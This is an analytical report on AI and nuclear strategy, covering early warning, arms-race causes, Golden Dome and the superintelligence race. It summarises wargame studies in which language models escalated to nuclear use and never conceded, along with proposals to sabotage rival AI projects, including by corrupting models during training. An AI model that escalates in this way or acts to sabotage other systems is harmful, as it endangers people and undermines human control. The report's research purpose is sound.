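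Too little trust causes different problems. Many Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating ones, although the newer designs were ready, and their army probably fought less well as a result. In a nuclear crisis, officers who distrusted a good system might ignore it when it correctly identified a false alarm. Horowitz accepts that a little mistrust could help guard against automation bias. He and Lauren Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI were particularly likely to be overconfident, so training should help.

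Officers may never learn how far to trust AI in nuclear warning, though. People learn how far to trust a navigation app because they use it every week and soon find out when it is wrong. A warning officer may see very few false alarms in a career, and nobody has ever seen a real attack. Together, Horowitz's two arguments also imply a risk for a lagging power, since a government that fears for its arsenal may adopt AI early, while its officers still overrate it.

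### Where AI is entering nuclear command

The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear AI is currently "taking a back seat" in the United States. The Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though Scharre and Depp cite protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattack as one area of progress. According to the Lawfare podcast, supporters of wider use want AI to pick out threats from large amounts of data and list possible responses for the president.

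Much less is known about Russia. No public source confirms that it uses machine learning in its early-warning satellites, radars or Perimeter. Its clearest plans for machine learning are in air defence, which is a conventional programme. But Russia's 2024 doctrine allows for a nuclear response to a massive air attack, so software that counts drones and predicts where they are going could help supply the data for a nuclear decision, even if nobody designed it for that.

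| Task | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | A contract with Anduril covers data from military satellites, including early-warning ones. How far AI interprets the warnings is not public | No confirmed use |
| Air defence | Not a condition for nuclear use in the same way | Announced for November 2026, without outside confirmation |
| Protecting command networks | In progress, according to War on the Rocks | Unknown |
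| Planning and intelligence | Confirmed in conventional war, including against Iran | Command software in development for conventional forces |
| Advice in a nuclear crisis | A goal since the 2018 nuclear review, with no confirmed use | Military authors want it, with no confirmed use |
| Decision to launch | The president | The president, or officers under Perimeter in most accounts |

### More time to decide, or less?

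Faster analysis could give a leader more time to decide. If software confirmed a Trident attack two minutes sooner, Russian leaders would have 7 to 12 minutes left instead of the 5 to 10 that Alexei Arbatov estimates. Horowitz thinks the extra time could allow more slow, deliberate thinking (which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 2) and less reliance on quick judgements (System 1).

Whether leaders get those two minutes depends on what else changes. If the armed forces save the time by removing the officer who checks the warning, the president has two more minutes but no longer has someone who might recognize a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. Commanders might also use the time to prepare missiles for launch sooner. A very confident assessment can also shorten the discussion, because advisers have less reason to ask for a second look when the screen shows a probability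 of 99%.

Russia's hypersonic and anti-satellite weapons shorten the time between detecting a launch and responding to it, according to the Irregular Warfare Center, which adds to the pressure on American leaders. Machines that act on their own analysis could also leave people no time to correct a mistake, and a nuclear launch cannot be reversed. Schwartz and Horowitz point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes, though the market recovered.

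AI is most likely to help if it is used to detect signs of an attack earlier and is not used in the later steps. Software that noticed unusual activity at a missile base hours before a launch would give leaders more time, however fast the missiles flew, but it would also give them more warnings to worry about.

### An automated threat over Estonia

Fear of a first strike is only one possible reason to automate nuclear command. In an article for War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state might do so because it feared a strike on its leaders, feared losing a conventional war too quickly, or wanted its nuclear threats to be more convincing. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal. That risk doesn't affect a computer's decision unless somebody has programmed the computer to account for it, so a leader who hands over the decision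 may seem more likely to carry out the threat.

Three survey experiments in Britain tested the last idea. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Respondents first read a vague version of the warning, then an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries. In one version of the threat, Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other an AI system launches as soon as Russian sensors detect a NATO attack.

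The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public. Those who read the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the version under Putin's control. Of those who read the automated threat, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9% of the other group. A second study, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, removed wording that stressed that the computer made the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

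The third study surveyed 117 members of parliament in October 2024, and each of them read both versions of the explicit threat.

| Members of parliament | Vague threat | Explicit, Putin decides | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the red line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Estimated chance of accidental use | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

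Automating the threat barely changed how likely the MPs thought a nuclear attack was, and the difference was not statistically significant. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, the MPs may have found it easier to excuse backing down because the machine was unprecedented.

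These results give Russia only a modest reason to automate. On the seven-point scale, making the threat explicit moved the MPs by 0.39 points, and automating it added 0.18. Putin can make an explicit threat without giving up any control. Respondents were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was on. A real Russian government would have to prove this, and its opponents might suspect a bluff. MPs answering a survey also have no allies to consult or intelligence briefings to read, and they don't command Britain's forces.

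Perimeter does not fit the idea of automation as a threat. The Soviet Union kept it secret for years, and it became widely known only when Blair described it in the *New York Times* in 1993, according to Gizmodo. Perimeter could still have reassured Soviet leaders, but it could not frighten an enemy that did not know about it.

### Language models in simulated crises

If leaders take advice from AI in a crisis, it might come from large language models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three of them play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same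 time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Across 21 games, opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and alerts, and after 18% of actions at or above the level of tactical nuclear use. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing.

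Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2, which lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with a time limit, mostly by escalating much further. This matters for launch on warning, which leaves only minutes to decide, although the games with deadlines also had different plots. Three moves reached all-out nuclear war, but a model deliberately chose only one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and the game's accident rule, which sometimes replaced a nuclear move with a more extreme one, raised it to the maximum.

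The rules explain some of this aggression. Territory shifted towards whichever side escalated further, and a big enough gain won the game outright. Some models played rising powers whose instructions said that "this opportunity may not come again", so their talk of acting before it was too late is weak evidence that a real lagging power would strike. Real leaders, unlike the models, also have families and cities to lose. The results apply only to these models under these rules, and 21 games are too few for precise estimates.

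Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, published in August 2026, uses simpler questions and far more of them. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers in which a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in as many as 2% of its answers.

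GPT-5.2 took part in both studies but used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games. Part of the difference arises because each game has many turns. If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each of 16 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's games, it would use them in about 28% of games. The rest presumably comes from the rules, the opponents and the way each crisis developed.

The models' answers also varied with the country they were advising, with nuclear options chosen in about 10% of answers for the United States and 31% for North Korea. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since some countries do threaten to use nuclear weapons earlier than others. Three models chose nuclear options more often when added sentences said the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The largest increase was 8.3 percentage points,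 for DeepSeek. Fear expressed in a question can therefore affect a model's advice, much as it did with VRYAN.

Neither study compares the models with people facing the same choices, and people also escalate in wargames. In one scenario of a wargame by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, between 11% and 21% of groups that could hack their opponent's nuclear command launched a nuclear attack. The studies also did not give officials a model's advice, so they cannot show whether a government would follow it.

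Asking a model the same question again might produce a different answer. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the benchmark's escalation questions. DeepSeek gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 42% of them, and Qwen to 27%. Russian developers build on both models, although further training or asking in Russian could change the results. A Russian officer who had ten minutes to decide and consulted such a system once would not know whether a second query would have produced the opposite recommendation.

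## Is competition in AI feeding a nuclear arms race?

Competition in AI has so far played a small part in the nuclear build-up between Russia and the United States, and missile defence has played a much larger one. In 1958 the political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race as a peacetime contest in which two states or alliances keep adding weapons because their aims conflict or because they fear each other. Two countries that buy new missiles in the same decade may only be replacing old ones, so spending alone is weak evidence of a race. The evidence is stronger if officials cite a rival's programme to justify their own and start theirs soon after it. A weapon whose design makes sense mainly as a response to the rival's is stronger evidence still, because a government can change its stated reasons more easily than a weapon's design.

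### From the ABM Treaty to Burevestnik

The best-documented chain of events starts with the ABM Treaty. In December 2001, George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave it, saying the country needed protection from terrorists and from small states with missiles. Putin called this a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. A day later, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned ICBMs with more than one warhead. Such missiles can overwhelm a missile shield. Alexei Arbatov, writing for the Russian International Affairs Council, argues that the American withdrawal started the collapse of nuclear arms control and had no compelling strategic reason.

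In March 2018 Putin presented several new weapons and said Russia had developed them because the United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Their designs support his explanation. American interceptors are meant to hit warheads coasting through space on a predictable path. The Avangard warhead glides and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere at many times the speed of sound, the Burevestnik cruise missile can fly around the radars, and the Poseidon torpedo travels underwater. If Russia had only wanted to match the size of the American arsenal, it could have bought more ordinary missiles.

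Soviet engineers were already working on gliding warheads in the 1980s because they were worried about Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. America's 2002 withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty revived old projects as well as starting new ones.

The Pentagon published its 2018 nuclear review four weeks before Putin's speech, so any response in it to his new weapons must have been based on what American intelligence already knew. This complicates Stefanovich's account, in which Washington used those weapons to justify its own arsenal. The review proposed a low-yield warhead for submarines and a new sea-launched cruise missile, and justified both largely by Russia's tactical weapons. The Pentagon responded more clearly in January 2019, when its missile defence review cited Russian and Chinese hypersonic weapons as a reason for more sensors in space.

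### Late missiles and fast announcements

In October 2025 Russia tested its Burevestnik missile over a claimed 14,000 km in about 15 hours, according to Kristensen and Korda. That is an average of about 930 km/h, roughly the speed of an airliner. A missile that spends hours in the air is poorly suited to a disarming strike but could still be used to retaliate after one. Kristensen and Korda think it is probably several years from deployment, which seems inconsistent with Ryabkov's claim that it has passed its trials.

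Putin announced a Poseidon test a few days later. By the end of the month, Donald Trump had ordered the Pentagon to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary soon said that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. Days after Trump's order, Putin still asked his government for proposals on resuming tests, according to CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons*. The two sides reacted to each other within about two weeks, but mostly with announcements.

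Both countries' new nuclear missiles are years behind schedule. Russia's heavy ICBM, Sarmat, is more than eight years late. Most of its test launches have failed, and one in 2025 badly damaged the launch site. The new American ICBM, Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81% over its original budget, so Minuteman III will have to stay in service until at least 2050. The American intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment says Russia is modernising "amid multiple failed tests", a passage translated into Polish in Portal Obronny's *Rosyjski arsenał jądrowy. Między modernizacją a globalnym odstraszaniem*. The delays show that both countries' factories are struggling, but they are weak evidence of whether either government wants to slow down.

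Russia has been quicker with Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile that can carry at least six warheads, nuclear or conventional. Russia fired a conventional version at Ukraine in November 2024 and appears to have deployed the missile to Belarus in December 2025. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty would have banned it, but the United States left that treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

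### Golden Dome

Trump ordered the missile shield now called Golden Dome in January 2025. His order cited "next-generation delivery systems" that "peer and near-peer adversaries" were developing, quoted in 10News' *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' now estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*. Russia had built some of those systems to get past American missile defences, so each country now justifies its programme by pointing to the other's. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, made the same case to Congress in April 2026. The current system has only 44 interceptors to protect the United States from ICBMs, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. If it took four interceptors to be fairly sure of stopping one warhead, the system could stop about eleven.

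Trump said in May 2025 that the shield would cost $175 billion, and Guetlein has since raised this to $185 billion. A year after Trump's estimate, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) put the figure at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein replied that the CBO was "not estimating what I'm building", and the Pentagon has published too little about the design for outsiders to tell who is right. Completion has slipped to 2035, according to MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*.

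Most of the CBO's total pays for interceptors in orbit, which would hit missiles in the first three to five minutes of flight, while the engines are still burning. A satellite low enough to reach a missile in that time soon moves out of range, so the system needs a great many satellites. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that engaging ten ICBMs launched almost together would take 7,800 satellites at $22 million each, and that nearly 1,600 would need replacing every year because each lasts about five years. The first set alone would cost about $172 billion, or $17 billion for each missile engaged. If Russia launched 20 missiles together, the United States would need about twice as many satellites. Jervis's first question was whether a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of offence, and here it offsets far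 less.

The CBO found that even its $1.2 trillion system could not fully counter a large Russian attack. Moscow worries more that a shield could stop its retaliation after an American first strike. In the earlier example of 100 mobile launchers, five missiles survived on average, and a shield built for ten might stop them all. Better tracking and better missile defence therefore reinforce each other, and AI could help with both. But a single Russian submarine carries 16 missiles, so such a shield would protect the United States from retaliation only if American forces had already found nearly all of Russia's missiles, including those at sea.

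The most obvious use of AI in Golden Dome is to save time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile's engines burn for 240 seconds, detecting and tracking it takes 60, and deciding to fire takes another 60. An interceptor that averages 5 km a second has 120 seconds left and can reach a missile 600 km away. If AI halves the decision time, the reach grows to 750 km, each satellite covers about 56% more area, and roughly 5,000 satellites could provide the same coverage as 7,800. Russia could cancel the gain with rockets that burn out 30 seconds sooner.

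No president could take part in a 30-second decision, so officers or software would need permission in advance to fire. Mistakenly shooting at a harmless space launch would be serious, though far less so than mistakenly launching a nuclear missile. Later in a missile's flight, AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but it would have few real examples to learn from because countries hide their best decoys from their enemies. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment accept that AI could strengthen missile defence, but expect rivals to adapt, as they have since the start of the nuclear age.

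Golden Dome may end up much smaller than the version the CBO costed. Guetlein has said the space-based interceptors will not go into production if they prove unaffordable. The Pentagon wants about $17.5 billion for the shield in 2027, but only $398 million is in the base budget, and the rest depends on Congress passing a separate spending bill.

Russia's public response has been mixed. In May 2025 Moscow and Beijing jointly called the project deeply destabilising, but two weeks later the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said it was a sovereign matter for the United States. In February 2026 Ryabkov said that Russia would take compensating military measures if Washington put missile defences in Greenland, according to Japan Today's *Russia is ready for new world with no nuclear arms limits*. Arbatov advises against matching each American weapon with a Russian equivalent. He prefers the cheaper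 Soviet approach of building mobile missiles and ways to penetrate missile defences, which Russia is more or less following already.

### Warheads since New START

Neither country seems to have added many deployed warheads since New START expired, though the evidence is thin. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a page updated as estimates change, lists 1,796 deployed strategic warheads for Russia in 2026 and 1,670 for the United States, plus about 100 American bombs in Europe.

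The Russian figure has risen for four years in a row. Tiền Phong's *Nga mở rộng kho vũ khí hạt nhân*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the Stockholm institute's data, gives 1,588 for 2022, 1,674 for 2023, 1,710 for 2024 and 1,718 for 2025. The latest rise, of 78, brings the total increase since 2022 to 13%, but it is mainly the result of analysts revising their estimate of what Russia had already deployed. The earlier rises took place while the treaty was still in force, so its expiry cannot explain them.

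The estimates date from the first three months of 2026, so neither side had much time to load more warheads, and the inspections that might have revealed any loading stopped years ago. Past forecasts are also a reason for caution. In 2020, US Strategic Command expected Russia's arsenal to grow significantly over the next decade, mainly in tactical weapons, but Kristensen and his colleagues see no public evidence of that growth so far.

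The United States has prepared to expand its deployed nuclear arsenal but has not visibly done so. The Air Force command in charge of ICBMs and bombers said in February 2026 that it was ready, if asked, to put more warheads on Minuteman III missiles and return all B-52s to nuclear duty. Thirty of the 76 B-52s now carry only conventional weapons, according to Il Giornale's *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico*. Converting the bombers would be quicker than adding warheads to the missiles because it requires only fairly small changes to wiring and switches. The United States and Russia had reportedly agreed informally to do nothing drastic for six months, according to Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). That period ended in August.

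Some American strategists want a larger nuclear force. The Atlantic Council's *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* argues for about 2,400 deployed warheads, 44% more than now, to deter Russia and China together. In September 2026, Pentagon officials were previewing a push on tactical weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026).

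### China as the third party

China makes the contest harder to stop. If Russia insists on having as many warheads as the United States, and the United States insists on having as many as Russia and China combined, they cannot both succeed while China has any warheads. Neither government has stated its aim quite so rigidly, but American arguments for a larger force tend toward the second aim.

Kristensen and Korda estimate that China's arsenal grew from about 600 warheads to 620 in 2025. The Pentagon expects about 1,000 by 2030, which would require adding 75 to 95 a year. China already has more ICBM launchers than either Russia or the United States, although many of its new silos may be empty.

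Some Chinese researchers link the survival of China's nuclear arsenal to American AI. On 23 November 2026 the New York Times published an investigation based on more than 100 recent Chinese military and civilian studies and on interviews with experts and former American officials. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing wrote that AI and other technologies might shorten American nuclear decision-making from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, described a Chinese fear that the United States could strike any weapon as soon as it left its hiding place or started to move, as UDN's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？* reports.

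The 90-second scenario would help an attacker, but not in proportion to the decision time saved. A launcher moving at 40 km/h can travel 30 km during a 15-minute decision and a 30-minute missile flight. With a 90-second decision, it can travel 21 km, which cuts the area the attacker has to cover by about half. The attacker would still have to find the launcher first, and the investigation does not show that AI can do that.

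It is also hard to tell how far these studies reflect what Chinese leaders believe. The investigation contains no official statement from Beijing, and researchers who study a threat have some reason to emphasise it. The studies also do not all reach the same conclusions. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* reports that two Chinese military institutes warned this year that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command. However, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told the Times that the risks from American AI weigh heavily in China's strategic thinking.

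Fear of AI could help sustain China's nuclear build-up and, according to the Times, might make Beijing less willing to accept limits. It cannot have started the build-up, which Xi Jinping began about ten years ago, before most of the advances that now worry these researchers. More Chinese warheads would affect Russia indirectly by strengthening the American case for a larger arsenal, which Russia would then want to match.

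### How much of this is due to AI?

| Possible cause | What it explains best | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Avangard, Poseidon and Burevestnik | Russia's large stock of tactical weapons |
| War in Ukraine | Oreshnik's use in combat, and Russia's heavier reliance on nuclear threats | Why Russia's nuclear programmes have slowed during the war |
| China's growth | American calls for more deployed warheads | Russian weapons announced in 2018 |
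| Ageing weapons | Sentinel, new submarines, and most of Russia's new ICBMs | Entirely new types of weapon |
| Domestic industry | Why costly programmes survive delays and overruns | Why they started when they did |
| AI | Some Chinese fears about hidden missiles, and part of the hope that a missile shield could work | Nearly everything planned before the late 2010s |

Several of these causes usually work together. The Federation of American Scientists' yearly review of Russian forces, translated by Topwar.ru as *Российский ядерный арсенал в 2026 году*, attributes Russia's modernisation partly to a desire for parity with the United States. It also mentions Russia's weaker conventional forces and its long-held belief that American missile defence threatens its deterrent. The war in Ukraine has further weakened Russia's conventional forces, which increases the value of nuclear weapons, but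 it has also taken money and factory capacity that the nuclear programmes needed.

Industry's influence is hard to separate from the other pressures because contractors and generals often want the same thing. Kristensen and Korda list lobbying among the usual causes of modernisation and note that officials dismissed apparently workable and much cheaper alternatives before approving Sentinel. In April 2026 the Pentagon announced awards worth up to $3.2 billion to twelve companies for space-based interceptor prototypes. Those companies now have a reason to support Golden Dome, whatever Russia does. National pride also matters. Stefanovich thinks status explains a good deal of the worldwide interest in hypersonic weapons, and suspects that some countries call a missile hypersonic mainly for prestige.

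Even without military AI, Russia and the United States would still be replacing their missiles, and Russia would still have built Burevestnik. American officials have justified Golden Dome by pointing to Russian and Chinese missiles, and Russian officials have complained about the shield itself. Kommersant reported that in November 2026 Ryabkov said it would be rash to treat stability as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of arms were appearing, but those include far more than AI.

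AI could still come to play a larger part in the arms race. Kristensen and Korda suggest that the most important motive for modernisation may be to keep a secure second strike as rivals improve their weapons and defences. AI that made launchers easier to track or missiles easier to intercept would strengthen that motive. The resulting spending might then appear in budgets as extra missiles or new missile defences, with no sign that AI was the cause.

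### Is "AI arms race" the right name?

Many researchers dislike the phrase "AI arms race". Paul Scharre argued in 2021 that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race, and that AI is more like electricity or the computer than a missile. Companies develop most AI for paying customers, and would continue to do so if Russia and the United States ended their rivalry. There is also no agreed way to count a country's AI, as there is for its missiles. Scharre was still concerned that armed forces that believe they are in a race may cut corners on safety.

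Stefanovich took the opposite view in 2025, writing that an arms race in new technologies had already begun and was growing. Some developments since Scharre wrote support this view. The Pentagon now requests tens of billions of dollars for AI and autonomous weapons and buys directly from the leading AI companies. AI's commercial origins do not rule out an arms race either, since private firms built warships and bombers in many earlier ones.

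The phrase "AI arms race" fits particular military uses better than it fits AI as a whole. Drone makers in Russia and Ukraine respond to each other's jamming and guidance software within months, but they are doing so in wartime, which Huntington's definition of an arms race excludes. In frontier AI, the United States is competing mainly with China, and Russia's strategy does not aim to match the leaders. On a strict reading, therefore, the United States and Russia are not in an AI arms race.

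Russia can respond to American AI without building its own. It never built missile defences to match America's, and spent much of its effort on weapons that could get past them. If Moscow came to believe that American software could find its mobile missiles, it could build more launchers, decoys and Burevestnik nuclear-powered cruise missiles, which would suit its industry far better than a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips.

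## What might a nuclear power do if a rival neared a decisive lead in AI?

Launchers and decoys take years to build, but some AI researchers and policy analysts think a country could gain an overwhelming lead in AI much faster and then use it to neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, the Los Alamos researchers Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but noted that other governments would keep such a breakthrough secret. A nuclear power might also act before any breakthrough if it believed one was coming.

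### From better AI to a disarmed rival

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people, and superintelligence would far surpass them. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead big enough for complete world domination. A lead over a nuclear power would be decisive if the leading state no longer had to fear retaliation.

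Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their reasoning, which Hendrycks later spelled out with a colleague, has roughly four steps:

1. AI systems take over AI research and design their own successors with little human help.
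2. The country where this happens first pulls far ahead, because each improvement speeds up the next.
3. Its AI scientists and engineers invent weapons and defences faster than any rival can respond.
4. Some of these inventions let it destroy the rival's nuclear forces or stop the missiles that survive.

If each of the four steps had a 60% chance of following the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 13% chance (0.6⁴). That is unlikely, but no Russian planner would ignore a 13% chance of losing the country's deterrent.

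Critics have doubts about every step. The analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, so neither may get far ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites others who expect spies to erase any lead, and sceptics who note that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether the winner of the race could dominate the losers.

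The timing is uncertain too. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers gave a combined estimate of a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues write that many experts now expect AGI within a decade, and that AI's growing role in writing AI software may be an early sign of the first step.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states will sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, rather than wait for its last step, and that the threat of sabotage could deter such bids. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

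A nuclear power could start by spying on a rival's AI project and covertly interfering with it, for example by corrupting a model during training. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas this strategy, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would stop a project before it was finished. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

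*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the campaign against Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent, along with Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. But neither Germany nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and North Korea's arsenal grew anyway.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

A nuclear attack crosses an obvious line, as Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, but AI progress is gradual. Hendrycks proposes treating fully automated AI research as the red line. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this line comes dangerously late. A country could also approach it in steps each too small to justify an attack. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do,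 and a foreign government would have to judge this from a distance.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. The comparison is limited, because a blackout would be obvious, while a data centre looks much the same from outside whether people or machines are directing the research.

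Spies could help a government judge whether a rival is nearing a decisive lead, but they would make mistakes. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that China would probably notice an American project nearing superintelligence from its energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the large projects a spy agency watches are nearing superintelligence, and that the agency detects 90% of those but wrongly suspects 10% of the rest. Only about a third of its alarms would be correct (0.045/0.14), so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a project that was not nearing superintelligence.

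MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to one made before the attack. Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI describes war games in which the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed them but never stopped them, though it admits that the sample is small. If sabotage only causes delay, a government determined to stop its rival would have to threaten wider attacks, which are more likely to lead to war.

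Analysts led by Iskander Rehman of RAND add that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a country loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay is still useful if it gives governments time to agree on inspections. A country that refused inspections and fortified its data centres would have to divert money from research and would reveal its intentions.

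Rehman's group also warns that a government might attack because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race to superintelligence, and that MAIM's proposals for inspections and agreed limits would reduce it. They are right that governments would be tempted to sabotage a rival's project with or without MAIM. But the inspections and limits that would make sabotage safer depend on agreements that rivals have not made. Without those agreements, MAIM gives governments a reason to prepare attacks but little help in deciding when not to launch them.

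### A race that the risk of ruin does not slow

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines why governments might rush to deploy AGI even if they thought it could ruin them. His model has two equal rivals. The prize is worth V, deploying costs I, and the AI works safely with probability p. If it fails, it does damage D to both countries. The loser of the race gets a share S of the prize. The expected payoffs are:

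- for the country that deploys first, (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I
- for the other country, SpV − (1 − p)D

The expected damage, (1 − p)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a government compares leading with following. Leading is better once the value of the prize, V, exceeds I/((1 − 2S)p), however large D is. Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, so S is about zero. If I is 10, D is 1,000 and p is 0.9, a government will race for any prize worth more than about 11, but the winner can expect to come out ahead only if the prize is worth more than about 122. Between those values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", both governments race even though the winner can expect a loss.

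He contrasts the race with a nuclear first strike, where p is the chance of disarming the enemy and D is the damage if the strike fails. A government that waits loses nothing, because each side's ability to retaliate deters the other from attacking. A strike is therefore worthwhile only if V exceeds (I + (1 − p)D)/p.

| Chance of success (p) | Prize needed to join the AI race | Prize needed to justify a nuclear first strike |
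|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 9,100 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 1,020 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 122 |

The last two columns differ only because of what happens to a government that waits. In Tan's race, waiting is no safer than deploying because the rival will deploy anyway. If there were a 50% chance that the rival would also hold back, the prize needed to join the race at p = 0.9 would rise from 11 to about 67. If the rival were certain to hold back, the prize needed would be 122, the same as for a first strike. The result therefore depends on each government believing that it cannot stop the other. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation can hold before a race begins if the expected harm from unsafe AI is greater than the advantage of being first.

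Tan's other key assumption is that the loser has no second strike. He cites Bostrom for the idea that AGI would let its owner dominate in every field, but he doesn't explain how it would find a submarine or stop a missile. Deploying a successful AI would not by itself destroy any Russian warheads. The United States would still have to decide whether to use it against Russia's nuclear forces, and peace could continue if it chose not to. The first-strike formula fits that decision better than the race formula.

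A country that lost the race but kept its nuclear arsenal could probably keep its independence, which would raise S, its share of the prize. With p at 0.9, raising S from zero to 0.4 increases the prize needed to make joining the race worthwhile from 11 to about 56. If S were 0.5, neither country would gain anything by being first. Tan suggests that governments could slow the race by agreeing to share the prize, and a secure nuclear arsenal might have some of the same effect without an agreement.

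However, if AI really raised the chance of disarming Russia to 90%, the first-strike formula would make a strike look worthwhile for a gain only an eighth as large as the damage from a nuclear war. The risk of a strike therefore depends largely on whether AI could raise that chance so far, and on whether a president would believe a computer's estimate that it had.

### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

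Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, and then on the podcast 80,000 Hours, that nuclear deterrence would probably survive advances in AI. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's weapons, cut the links that carry launch orders, or intercept whatever was fired. It could not rehearse the whole attack.

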